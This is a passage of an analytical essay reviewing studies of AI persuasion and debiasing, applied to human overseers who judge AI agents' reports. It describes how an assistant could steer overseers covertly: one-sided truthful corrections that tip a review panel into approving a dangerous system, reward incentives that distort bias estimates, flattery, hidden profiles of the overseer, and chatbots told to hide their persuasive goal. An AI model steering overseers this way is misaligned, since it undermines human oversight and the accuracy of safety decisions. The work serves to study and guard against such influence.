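In both experiments, a conversation with one of Google's Gemini models reduced belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did. It also reduced belief more than a fact-checked list of what was known, by 5.6 points in the first experiment and 6.5 in the second. Almost nothing was public about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on facts. It more often urged caution, asked people what evidence would change their minds and pointed them to reliable sources.

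The effects carried over to later events inconsistently. Two months after the first experiment, a gunman appeared on Trump's property. People who had discussed the earlier shooting with the AI had about half the odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the new incident. The Kirk conversations had no effect on beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower a month later, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

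These changes are also harder to call corrections, because when nobody yet knows what happened, lower suspicion may be better judgment or just a different guess. In 34 conversations, the model wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered. Removing those conversations hardly changed the immediate results, but an overseer would have to know the facts already to notice such a mistake.

### Better answers, but no better at finding them

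These experiments mainly tested whether people kept the conclusion the AI had argued for. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could then judge new items alone. Participants attended three sessions over a month. In each one they saw four news headlines with pictures, two real and two fabricated, and judged which were real. They discussed each item with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web, then judged it again. Finally, they judged four new items without help.

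Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points with the AI. But on the new items at the end of each session, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in week one. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI may help immediately but eventually damage people's ability to detect misinformation.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Of 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks, which left 67. Each unassisted test had four new items, so a fall of 15.3 points means the average person got about 0.6 fewer items right. No group did the same tasks without AI, so boredom or tiredness in the third session could have caused some or all of the decline.

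The items may also have differed in difficulty between sessions. The researchers divided 49 items among the three sessions. Accuracy on the fabricated ones fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real news held steady. If participants had only become more trusting, they should have got more of the real items right. So either they had become worse at telling real from fake, or the later fakes were harder to spot. Swapping the sets of items between participants, as Seabrooke and colleagues did with their headlines, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

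A better measure of learning is people's accuracy at the start of each session, before they talked to the AI. It was 6.8 points lower in week four than in week one, though the difference could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7). If the items were equally hard in both weeks, a month of these conversations taught people very little about spotting fakes and may have made them worse at it.

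The 21-point gain is also close to a best case, because the researchers had first removed the six items that the AI misjudged. In ordinary use, people would sometimes have believed the AI when it was wrong.

Many participants nonetheless felt that they were learning. The researchers classed 27% as having started out sceptical and come to believe that the AI was teaching them. The classification is rough, since the same participant's remarks illustrate both "growing skeptics" and "dependency developers", but the finding is a reason not to rely on overseers' own reports of whether an assistant has improved their judgment.

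The results of the 2024 experiments and the month-long study are compatible, because the experiments tested whether people kept an answer and the study tested whether they could find the next one. A good rebuttal can give people an answer they keep without giving them practice at finding others, because the AI chooses which claims to check, looks for the evidence and explains why it matters. Similarly, someone who watches a mechanic trace a fault to the fuel pump may remember the cause for years and still not know how to diagnose a different car.

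### Chatbots that ask instead of arguing

A Socratic chatbot, which guides people with questions instead of giving them an answer, ought to provide that practice. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested one with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. Unlike the month-long study, this one had a control group.

Participants judged real photographs with misleading captions. One showed a 2020 rally in Amish Ohio, with a caption claiming that more than 200,000 Amish people had registered to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024. Some participants got no correction, some got links, some read an explanation, and some talked to the chatbot. The chatbot asked them in turn whether the caption fitted the picture, whether it fitted the evidence, where the claim came from and how good the surrounding evidence was. It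 then summed up and gave its verdict.

Of the three kinds of help, the chatbot produced the largest immediate improvement in telling true claims from false ones, but it was tiny (d = 0.097). The average user did better than about 54% of the control group. A week later, without the chatbot, none of the three groups that had received help had an advantage over the control group. Chatbot users' performance had declined relative to the control group's, and in India this happened even on claims the chatbot had never discussed.

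Jaidka and colleagues suspect that a friendly, thorough conversation teaches people to trust the verdict when it should teach them the procedure. They cite an experiment in which 894 people received the same political information either from a chatbot or as a list. The chatbot group felt they had learned more but did worse at recognising misinformation. Another possibility is that participants gave the questions little thought because they knew a verdict was coming. A single session may also be too short to build a habit, although that would explain a lack of improvement better than a decline.

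Some evidence favours asking questions. In the month-long study, the AI's use of guiding questions correlated with people's later ability to detect fakes without help (r = 0.29). But this was one of many correlations, it only just reached significance, and the AI may have asked such questions more often of people who were already reasoning well. The 2023 experiment in which questions worked better than explanations measured how people did while they had the AI's help.

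Studies of teaching are a little more encouraging. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people writing in a second language improved their use of evidence and counterarguments more with an assistant that only asked questions than with feedback from teachers and classmates. In the paper's own trial, 65 secondary-school pupils wrote essays with either a Socratic chatbot or an ordinary educational one. About 40% of the pupils improved their essays. Pupils using the Socratic chatbot spent more of their dialogue on ideas, and pupils whose discussion led to a revision tended to gain more. The trial was too small to establish much about the chatbot's effect on the essays, and writing an argument is a different task from judging someone else's.

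Telling a model to ask questions is not enough to make it a good Socratic tutor. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated lessons on logical fallacies, GPT-4o repeated the student's point without adding anything in 60% of dialogues and never openly challenged it in 53%. Their tutor splits each argument into a claim, its evidence and the assumption that connects them, then presses the student on whichever part is missing or weak. Twenty people rated it above ordinary models, but their ratings don't show whether they learned from it.

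### What a corrected belief is worth to an overseer

For someone who judges new cases every day, the value of correcting a false belief depends on how often it comes up. Suppose Lena reviews 200 reports a year, 10 of them about these seals, and her suspicion would lead her to the wrong verdict on three of the 10. Talking her out of that suspicion would prevent three mistakes a year. Improving her skill enough to cut her errors from 20 to 18 per hundred reports would prevent four, and it would still help after the company had replaced the seals.

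Some beliefs, however, affect nearly every case, such as Lena's trust in the agent's tables. If an assistant used examples to persuade her that the tables often don't match the logs, she might check them in all 200 reports. Correcting one such belief could help more than a course on bias. But a lasting correction is not always good when the belief is about an AI system. The developer may fix the tables in the next version, and if Lena went on distrusting them, her distrust would itself be a bias.

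A deeper difficulty in applying the 2024 experiments to oversight is that Lena's assistant would have to decide for itself which of her beliefs are wrong. In the experiments, the researchers told the AI to argue against whatever conspiracy theory a participant named. That was nearly always the right side, since only about 1% of participants named a theory that was clearly true. If Lena's assistant could reliably identify her false beliefs in every new case, her employer would need her judgment much less. Otherwise, it will sometimes use the same persuasive skill against a true belief.

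### How persuasive AI has become

AI models are now more persuasive than expert humans, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people arguing for the same British policies. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale and the AI by about 13. In a later experiment, participants could donate to charity from a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations by 21p and professional canvassers by less than 7p.

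The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so a reader had little more than 20 seconds per claim, including the time to type a reply. At that speed, Lena could not look up many claims in the maintenance log.

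People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people felt their partner had lied (r = 0.05). The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to 10 months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2024 finding that belief in conspiracy theories stayed lower for two months, because the interval was much longer and opinions on policy may revert more easily than beliefs about what happened. Until someone repeats the conspiracy experiment with a follow-up of similar length, we won't know whether its effect lasts beyond two months.

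### Whether falsehoods persuade as well

Policy questions have no agreed right answer, so those results don't show whether the truth gives a persuader an advantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. About nine in 10 of the theories were false. Except where the table says otherwise, the AI was allowed to make things up.

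| Model | Fall in belief when it argued against the theory | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

With the standard GPT-4o, arguing the correct side gave an advantage of only one point, which could easily be chance. Participants also rated GPT-4o's arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory. They had chosen subjects they were undecided about, and Jones and colleagues' students were also easiest to mislead where they felt least sure. Overseers will often be unsure too, because people most want an assistant's help with questions they cannot settle themselves.

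The false beliefs were easy to reverse, at least straight away. After the conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. One participant began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. This rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory, then fell to 10% after the correction. The final answer is by far the most accurate of the three, but such large swings do not suggest that the participant had become a better judge of evidence. The correction also depended on researchers who knew what the AI had got wrong.

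The instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the harmful effect by about two-thirds and left the helpful one nearly intact. Part of the reason is that GPT-4o, once it had to stick to facts, failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote conspiracy theories even without that instruction, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. The successors to these models may behave differently, but the result shows that a developer can build in a preference for the truth.

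However, accurate sentences can still mislead. In each of the first two experiments, belief in the theories rose by about 11 points even among the conversations with the most accurate claims. The model had picked suggestive facts and left out the context, much as Lena's assistant did when it blamed the power supply.

People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, participants also drafted a social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for one, that share rose by only four to nine points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. If the same caution applies at work, an overseer who must write down and sign her reasons might be harder to mislead than one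 who only clicks "approve", though the experiment did not test that.

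## Tailoring the correction to one person

A correction that suits the average overseer can be wrong for a particular one. For example, lowering every estimate of the pump report by 15 points would leave the engineer Lena's estimate too high and make her colleague Tom's, which was already correct, too low.

Sometimes the same help has opposite effects on different people. In the COVID-19 experiment, hearing a single adviser made judges with mainstream views less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. *DeBiasMe* (Lim, 2025) proposes software that adapts to each student. It would flag likely biases in the student's questions to an AI and in the AI's answers, and students could make it more sensitive to a particular bias, such as confirmation bias. This is a position paper, and Lim tried out an early prototype but did not measure whether it improved anyone's judgment.

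To tailor a correction to one person, somebody has to estimate how biased she is. Whoever makes that estimate has a good deal of control over her verdict.

### Subtracting a person's bias

Suppose a reviewer's judgment has three parts:

r = t + b + e

Here r is the figure she gives, t is the true figure, b is her personal bias and e is random error, which averages out over many cases. The assistant subtracts its estimate of her bias, b̂:

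r − b̂ = t + (b − b̂) + e

If the assistant estimates a person's bias exactly, only the random error remains after the correction. Any mistake in the estimate shifts the verdict by the same amount. Lena's 80%, for example, is a true 50% plus 30 points of bias. An assistant that estimates her bias at 30 points brings her to 50%, and one that estimates it at 45 brings her to 35%.

A uniform correction subtracts the average bias from everyone's judgments, so each person keeps the difference between her own bias and the average. Tailoring does better only if the assistant's mistakes about individuals are smaller than those differences. Suppose reviewers' biases typically differ from the average by 10 points, and random error on a single report is typically 20 points. An assistant that averages a reviewer's errors over four past reports will typically misjudge her bias by 10 points (20 ÷ √4),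 which is no better than treating her as average. After 16 reports, the typical mistake falls to 5 points.

This calculation assumes that Lena's bias is stable and that someone knows the right answers to the past reports. Her 30 points came from a number in the first line, and a report that opened differently might not have biased her.

If nobody knows the right answers, the assistant has to use its own estimates in place of t. Suppose these are off by an average of a. The assistant will then measure her bias as b − a, and subtracting that gives:

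r − (b − a) = t + a + e

The correction has replaced her bias with the assistant's. For example, an assistant that underestimates the probability of faults by 12 points would conclude that an unbiased reviewer overestimates it by 12 points, and would "correct" her downwards. She would then agree with the assistant on average, and both would be 12 points too low.

Someone who wants a particular verdict doesn't need to estimate Lena's bias. He can move her from 80% to 20% by persuading her that she is biased by 60 points. If she denies it, her denial is weak evidence because of the bias blind spot.

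### How well models predict biased choices

An assistant that has just met an overseer might try to guess her biases from her background and a short conversation. Pilli and Nallur tested something close to this with 1,648 people in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026). A chatbot first asked people either easy questions or a tiring series of comparisons, then gave them classic decision problems. Some problems tested framing effects, where describing the same options differently changes people's choices, and others tested status quo bias, the preference for whatever is already in place. A language model predicted each person's choices from her demographic details and the conversation up to that point.

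GPT-4.1, the model that matched people's behaviour best overall, was right between 48% and 76% of the time, depending on the problem. Random guessing between two options would be right about half the time. Including the conversation improved accuracy significantly on two of the six problems, for instance from 62% to 76% on an investment decision. But when Pilli and Nallur replaced people's replies with random text, accuracy barely changed. The model was apparently using the structure of the conversation and very little of what the person had said.

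Even a correct prediction would not have shown how biased someone was. A framing effect is the difference between a person's answers to two versions of a problem, and each participant saw only one version. Someone who chose the cautious option might have chosen it under either version.

GPT-4.1 also became less accurate about people when instructed to act like a human who was highly susceptible to bias. It showed a significant bias in 11 of 12 combinations of problem and conversation, while real people showed a significant bias in 6 of the 12. An assistant that expects people to be this biased could easily correct people who have no bias to correct.

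However, the study tested guesses from a profile that contained little information. An assistant that had compared a year of Lena's verdicts with what later happened to the pumps would have much better evidence about her.

### Arguments fitted to a person's life

An assistant that wants to change an overseer's verdict will usually have to persuade her, and personal information might help with that too. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested this in *Annie, Are You Okay?* with 240 Americans who had invested in shares. Participants ranked three real pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. For each company, the researchers hid the name and provided market data, an argument for investing and an argument against. Participants then discussed the companies with GPT-5.4, which defended a ranking, before ranking them again.

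The researchers assigned this ranking by rotating through the six possible orders, whatever the participant had chosen, but the AI presented it as its own judgment. In every version of the experiment, the AI followed the same six-step argument and could use only the evidence on display. It reminded participants that the decision was theirs and never asked them to change it.

The researchers independently varied two kinds of tailoring. For half the participants, the AI matched its style to their personality, for example by sounding livelier with extraverts. For an independently assigned half, it fitted its arguments to their circumstances and values. Each of those replies connected a fact about the person's life, such as their age, job, income or household, to a point about the shares. One suggested phrase was "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip".

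| Outcome | Arguments not fitted to circumstances | Arguments fitted to circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2%* |
| Movement towards the AI's ranking (at most 4) | 0.98 | 1.48* |
| Change in ranking in any direction (at most 4) | 1.02 | 1.72* |
| Shift towards the AI in likelihood of investing (at most 200) | 27.4 | 27.6 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20* |
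| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Trusted the AI's performance (0 to 7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

Fitting the arguments to people's circumstances roughly doubled the odds of greater movement towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). Matching their style had no reliable effect. Even with neither kind of tailoring, 26.7% of people changed their ranking.

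None of the seven ratings people gave the AI changed detectably, including intelligence, likeability and trustworthiness. People noticed that the AI was using information about them and felt more influenced by it, but their views still shifted. An employer who asked overseers how much they trusted their assistant might therefore see no sign that it had begun to steer them.

The researchers had assigned the AI's ranking without regard to merit, so people could learn nothing about the companies from the AI's preference for it. The extra movement towards that ranking was therefore steering in the sense used here. But all six rankings were defensible, so the experiment can't show whether the same tailoring would move people from a right answer to a wrong one.

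The change may also have been shallow. Tailoring did not affect how far people's stated likelihood of investing shifted towards the AI's preferences, even though this was measured on a 100-point scale, which should register changes of mind that a ranking of three items misses. Perhaps it mainly reordered shares that people already rated about equally. Tailoring raised the total change in rankings by 0.70 but movement towards the AI's ranking by only 0.50, so not all of the extra change favoured the AI. Some participants may have thought again about which shares suited them, as a good adviser would want. They had no money at stake, and the researchers did not check whether their new rankings lasted.

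People who had disagreed most with the AI moved furthest towards it, though they judged its ranking less right. They moved further partly because someone who already agrees can't move any closer. The share of the gap that people closed did not depend on where they started. Less experienced investors felt more influenced than experienced ones (5.14 against 4.29), but there was no sign that tailoring affected them more strongly.

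### Why personal data often adds little

Experiments on political persuasion have mostly found smaller effects. In the largest, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with AI models. Some models had information about the person's views, and some had also learned from data on people's age, gender, party and other characteristics. Personal data increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of using it added more than one point. Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence made more difference, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

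Tailoring can make a message less persuasive if the profile is wrong. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, compared short messages written by GPT-4. Messages tailored to the reader's real characteristics moved opinion by 4.8 points and untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Messages tailored to the wrong characteristics moved it by 3.1 points, significantly less than untailored ones. Tailoring to nine characteristics worked no better than tailoring to one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

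One prominent result in favour of tailoring has weakened. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would come to agree with it more were 81.2% higher than with a human debater. The paper also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with this information than without it, but their *Author Correction* (2026) identifies a calculation error in that comparison. The estimated advantage in odds is 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data are consistent with a large benefit or none.

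Some evidence favours tailoring. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also reports that political advertisements were more persuasive when tailored to personality. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their own null result does not show that personalisation can't work.

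An experiment closer to an overseer's work found that one form of tailoring made an AI less persuasive by one measure. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in Britain about a flood barrier for an invented city. Experts recommended setting aside a budget for the barrier's risks, and an AI assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. The AI made the same arguments to everyone, but explained them to some participants with analogies from their job, studies or hobbies. Used alone, these analogies reduced the AI's effect on confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. They had no detectable effect on decisions. In every version, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

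The stock experiment may differ because someone's age and income affect how much investment risk she should take. Fitting an argument to them can therefore add a reason, whereas an analogy from gardening adds no reason for or against a flood budget. Yazan and colleagues cite a study that fits this account. It found that matching explanations to people's own decision criteria increased agreement with an AI in two of three tasks. But nobody has tested the idea by comparing relevant and irrelevant personal facts in the same experiment.

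If it is right, Lena's circumstances should matter little when she judges whether the seals are to blame, and more when she decides how much risk to accept. An assistant could remind her that she would have to answer for another pump failure, or that replacing the seals would use up her team's budget. Both reminders could be true, but they would push her in different directions.

These experiments mostly involved a single session, whereas an overseer may use the same assistant every day. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile from a questionnaire, and a third had neither. Repeated use affected how competent and useful people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. But the personalised versions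 changed some of the ways people sought advice and shared information.

### Correcting only some of the reviewers

An assistant can steer a group by choosing whom to correct, even if it isn't especially persuasive and says nothing false. Suppose ten reviewers estimate the risk that a new AI system will fail dangerously. The true risk is 10%. Five reviewers say 16% and five say 4%, and their company will approve the system only if the average is below 8%.

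| Whom the assistant corrects | Average estimate | Decision | Average individual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | Refuse | 6 points |
| Only the five who said 16% | 7% | Approve | 3 points |
| Only the five who said 4% | 13% | Refuse | 3 points |
| Everyone | 10% | Refuse | 0 points |

The panel should refuse the system, because the true risk is above 8%. Without help, it does refuse, because its members' errors cancel out. If the assistant tells only the five high reviewers that the risk is 10%, and they believe it, the panel approves the system. Yet everything the assistant said is true, and the average individual error falls from 6 percentage points to 3.

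Before the correction, the panel's average was exactly right, and the reviewers' mean squared error was 36, all of it variance. Afterwards the error was 18, with 9 from variance and 9 from squared bias, because the correction had moved the average 3 points off. The correction would still look like a success in an evaluation that scored each reviewer separately, since it halved the mean squared error.

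The assistant doesn't need to reach all five. Each correction lowers the average by 0.6 points, so four are enough to bring it to 7.6%.

This result depends on averaging. If the reviewers voted on whether the risk was below 8%, they would split five to five before and after the correction, because 10% is still above the limit. A truthful correction cannot turn a right vote into a wrong one, but a correction based on a wrong figure can. Voting also does not account for how far each reviewer's estimate is from the limit.

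An assistant's corrections can become one-sided without anyone intending it. A company may soon learn that its reviewers wrongly refused a good system, because its developers will complain, but a bad system that the reviewers wrongly approved may run for years before it fails. The company's records would then identify overcautious reviewers long before overly lenient ones, and an assistant that learned from those records would mostly correct the overcautious reviewers.

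### Signs that a correction may be steering

Corrections that always point the same way are suspicious mainly when reviewers err in both directions on cases with known answers. If reviewers err equally often in each direction, the chance that ten independent corrections all point the same way is 1 in 512. But reviewers may share a bias. The testers in Anthropic's study let most of the dangerous commands through, so an honest assistant would nearly always have urged them to be more cautious.

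Another danger is a profile that the overseer can't see. If Lena doesn't know that the assistant has recorded her as overestimating supplier faults by 30 points, she can't reply that the figure comes from a single report. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* argues that when a chatbot adapts its explanation to what it knows about a user, its omissions and aims are harder to inspect than the order of search results. Knowing about the tailoring may not be enough protection, though, since the people in the stock experiment noticed it and were influenced anyway.

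An assistant may also treat a disagreement about values as a bias. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish what someone wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because for any reasonable account of a person there is another of similar complexity in which she wants the exact opposite and systematically acts against her own wants.

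An observer needs some assumptions about what counts as a mistake. People share many of these assumptions, so they often agree about when someone is being irrational, but they are less likely to agree about contested values. A reviewer who rejects many outputs may overestimate the chance of a flaw, or she may believe that a missed flaw does far more harm than a wrongful rejection. Her employer could ask her to estimate the probability of a flaw each time she gives a verdict. If her estimates match how often flaws turn up, she isn't overestimating the risk, and an assistant that "corrects" her verdicts is overruling her view of how much harm each kind of error does.

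Finally, if the developer rewards the assistant for accurate verdicts, it does best by estimating b correctly. But if the developer rewards it for Lena's agreement with the agent's report, it does best with whatever estimate closes the gap between her figure and the report's. Lena says 80% and the report gives 90%, so the assistant would tell her that she is 10 points too low, when she is actually 30 points too high.

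An assistant rewarded for pleasing her has a different incentive, which is to tell her she isn't biased. Rahman and colleagues describe research by Cheng and colleagues in which people trusted and preferred an AI that affirmed their views. The AI made them more certain they were right, even though its advice led to less constructive intentions. Overseers who rate their own assistants could end up training them not to correct popular biases.

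### Would it be better to say nothing?

A defender of tailoring can reply that staying silent also affects the outcome. If all ten reviewers had said 4%, an assistant that knew the true risk and kept quiet would have let the company approve a dangerous system. In the original example, silence led to the right decision only because the errors happened to cancel out. Withholding a correction also leaves people with false beliefs that may affect their later decisions, some of which they will make alone.

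This is a good argument against a general rule of silence, but it doesn't justify correcting only one side. An assistant that knows the true risk is 10% knows that 4% and 16% are both wrong. It could tell all ten reviewers, and the panel would reach the right decision with every individual error corrected. If it tells only the five whose estimates are too high, it withholds a correction from the other five, and the defender's own argument against silence applies to them too.

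The choice is harder when the assistant knows less, for example when it has good evidence that five reviewers usually overestimate risk by 6 points but no record for the other five. Correcting those five is reasonable if they are making separate decisions. If all ten sit on a panel, correcting five could change the verdict, and the assistant can't tell whether the new average is better or worse without knowing something about the other five. It could still tell the whole panel what it knows and what it doesn't, and let them decide whether to adjust the average.

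Setting a rule before anyone gives an estimate would help, because the assistant couldn't then choose its corrections to produce a particular verdict. But even a rule that seems neutral can correct errors on only one side. Suppose the true risk is again 10%, and five reviewers say 17% while seven say 5%, averaging 10%. A rule to correct every error of more than six points would change only the high estimates and lower the average to about 7%. The company would then wrongly approve the system, even though nobody intended that result.

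## How an assistant could work openly and be checked

A rule that an employer sets in advance can still produce one-sided corrections, so someone has to see what the assistant is doing and compare it with the right answers. The simplest protection is to tell the engineer Lena when the assistant is trying to influence her. In experiments, telling people this has often had very little effect on their decisions, though telling them the purpose of the influence can make a large difference.

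### Whether a warning protects people

Critics of nudges used to assume that nudges worked best on people who didn't know about them. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this in *Warning* (2015), using hypothetical forms on which people say what medical care they would want near death. The researchers had already ticked answers that favoured either prolonging life or keeping the patient comfortable, and participants could change them.

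Among people who didn't know this, 46.9% chose comfort over specific treatments when the form favoured comfort, and 30.2% did when it favoured prolonging life, a gap of about 17 points. The gap was about 10 points among people who knew beforehand, and 11 points when people found out afterwards and filled in a blank form. The ticked answers made no difference to the general aim people chose for their care. More than three-quarters chose comfort, and they seem to have already made up their minds about that.

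Later studies have mostly found that openness does not weaken nudges. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) pooled 117 effects from 23 publications in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*. Openness slightly helped nudges aimed at behaviour and made no difference to other outcomes. An earlier version, *‘Fear of the Light’?*, put the average effect of openness at 0.04 standard deviations, but results varied so much between studies that openness may well strengthen some nudges and weaken others. Michaelsen cites one study in *Transparency and nudging* in which openness cut a nudge's success from 62% to 50%. In *Transparency effects on policy compliance*, people opted out of a default less often when its sponsor had announced it.

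Supporters of nudges welcome these results, which mean they can be honest and still get the behaviour they want. But the results are discouraging for an overseer, because a warning that doesn't weaken a helpful nudge probably won't weaken a harmful one either. The results may not apply to an AI that argues, since defaults account for 88% of the effects in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*. All but two of the studies also took place online or in a laboratory.

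### Knowing that it is an AI, and knowing what it wants

Telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to do little to change how much it persuades them. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Esther Boissin and colleagues in which 955 people discussed a doubtful belief with GPT-4o. Some were told they were talking to an AI, and others to an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points and belief in other unsupported ideas by about 6, whichever label people saw. Only 45% of the "expert" group thought the expert was human, but belief fell by similar amounts among those who did. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of more than 1,500 Americans in which labels on written political messages also made no difference to how persuasive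 the messages were.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI might even make it more persuasive. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they came from another participant. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. Boissin's results may differ because that experiment compared the AI with an expert rather than an ordinary person.

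Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice. A second saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its goal.

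| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because 98% to 99% of people knew they were talking to an AI even without it. People who saw the instructions reported arguing back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not noticeably angrier and stayed in the conversation slightly longer.

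In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, a warning that the AI would try to change people's minds made no clear difference. One explanation for the contrast is that the British participants learned both the AI's goal and that it had been told to hide that goal. The instruction to hide it is itself a reason for suspicion, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which part of the disclosure mattered. If the secrecy mattered most, an honest assistant that disclosed its instructions might lose little influence.

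A smaller shift isn't necessarily better, either. The disclosure appeared to reduce persuasion on all 60 policies, none of which had a right answer, so it may have made people resist good and bad arguments alike. Suppose an assistant moves Lena either from 30 points off to the right answer or from the right answer to 30 points off. A warning that halved every move would leave her 15 points off each time, a squared error of 225. Without the warning, her squared error would be 0 when the assistant was right and 900 when it was wrong. By this measure, the warning would help on average only if the assistant were right less than three-quarters of the time.

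### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

In one experiment, a single openly persuasive conversation changed people's opinions more than eight weeks of covert persuasion did. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation moved it by 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question.

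This result is reassuring about everyday chatbots, because people rarely ask them about economic policy and can't be forced to listen to a lecture on it. But the experiment doesn't show that a covert argument is weaker than an open one of the same length, because the open conversation was devoted to the policy, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up.

An overseer has less protection. Lena consults her assistant about the decision she has to make, and her employer can require her to use the assistant.

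### What disclosure does for consent

Disclosure can change whether the overseer has agreed to the influence, even when it doesn't change the verdict. In the medical experiment, people who knew about the ticked answers could object to them or ignore them, but many still followed them. *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare* (Gerver, Banerjee and John, 2024) treats whether a nudge works and whether people consent to it as separate questions. If an assistant changes Lena's verdict, that isn't evidence that she would have accepted its method.

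The British chatbot experiment suggests that, to consent, she would need to know the assistant's aim, its instructions and what its developer rewards it for. The rewards matter because incentives can distort a correction. Telling her only that it is an AI isn't enough, because she knows that already. Disclosure also lets other people react. Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

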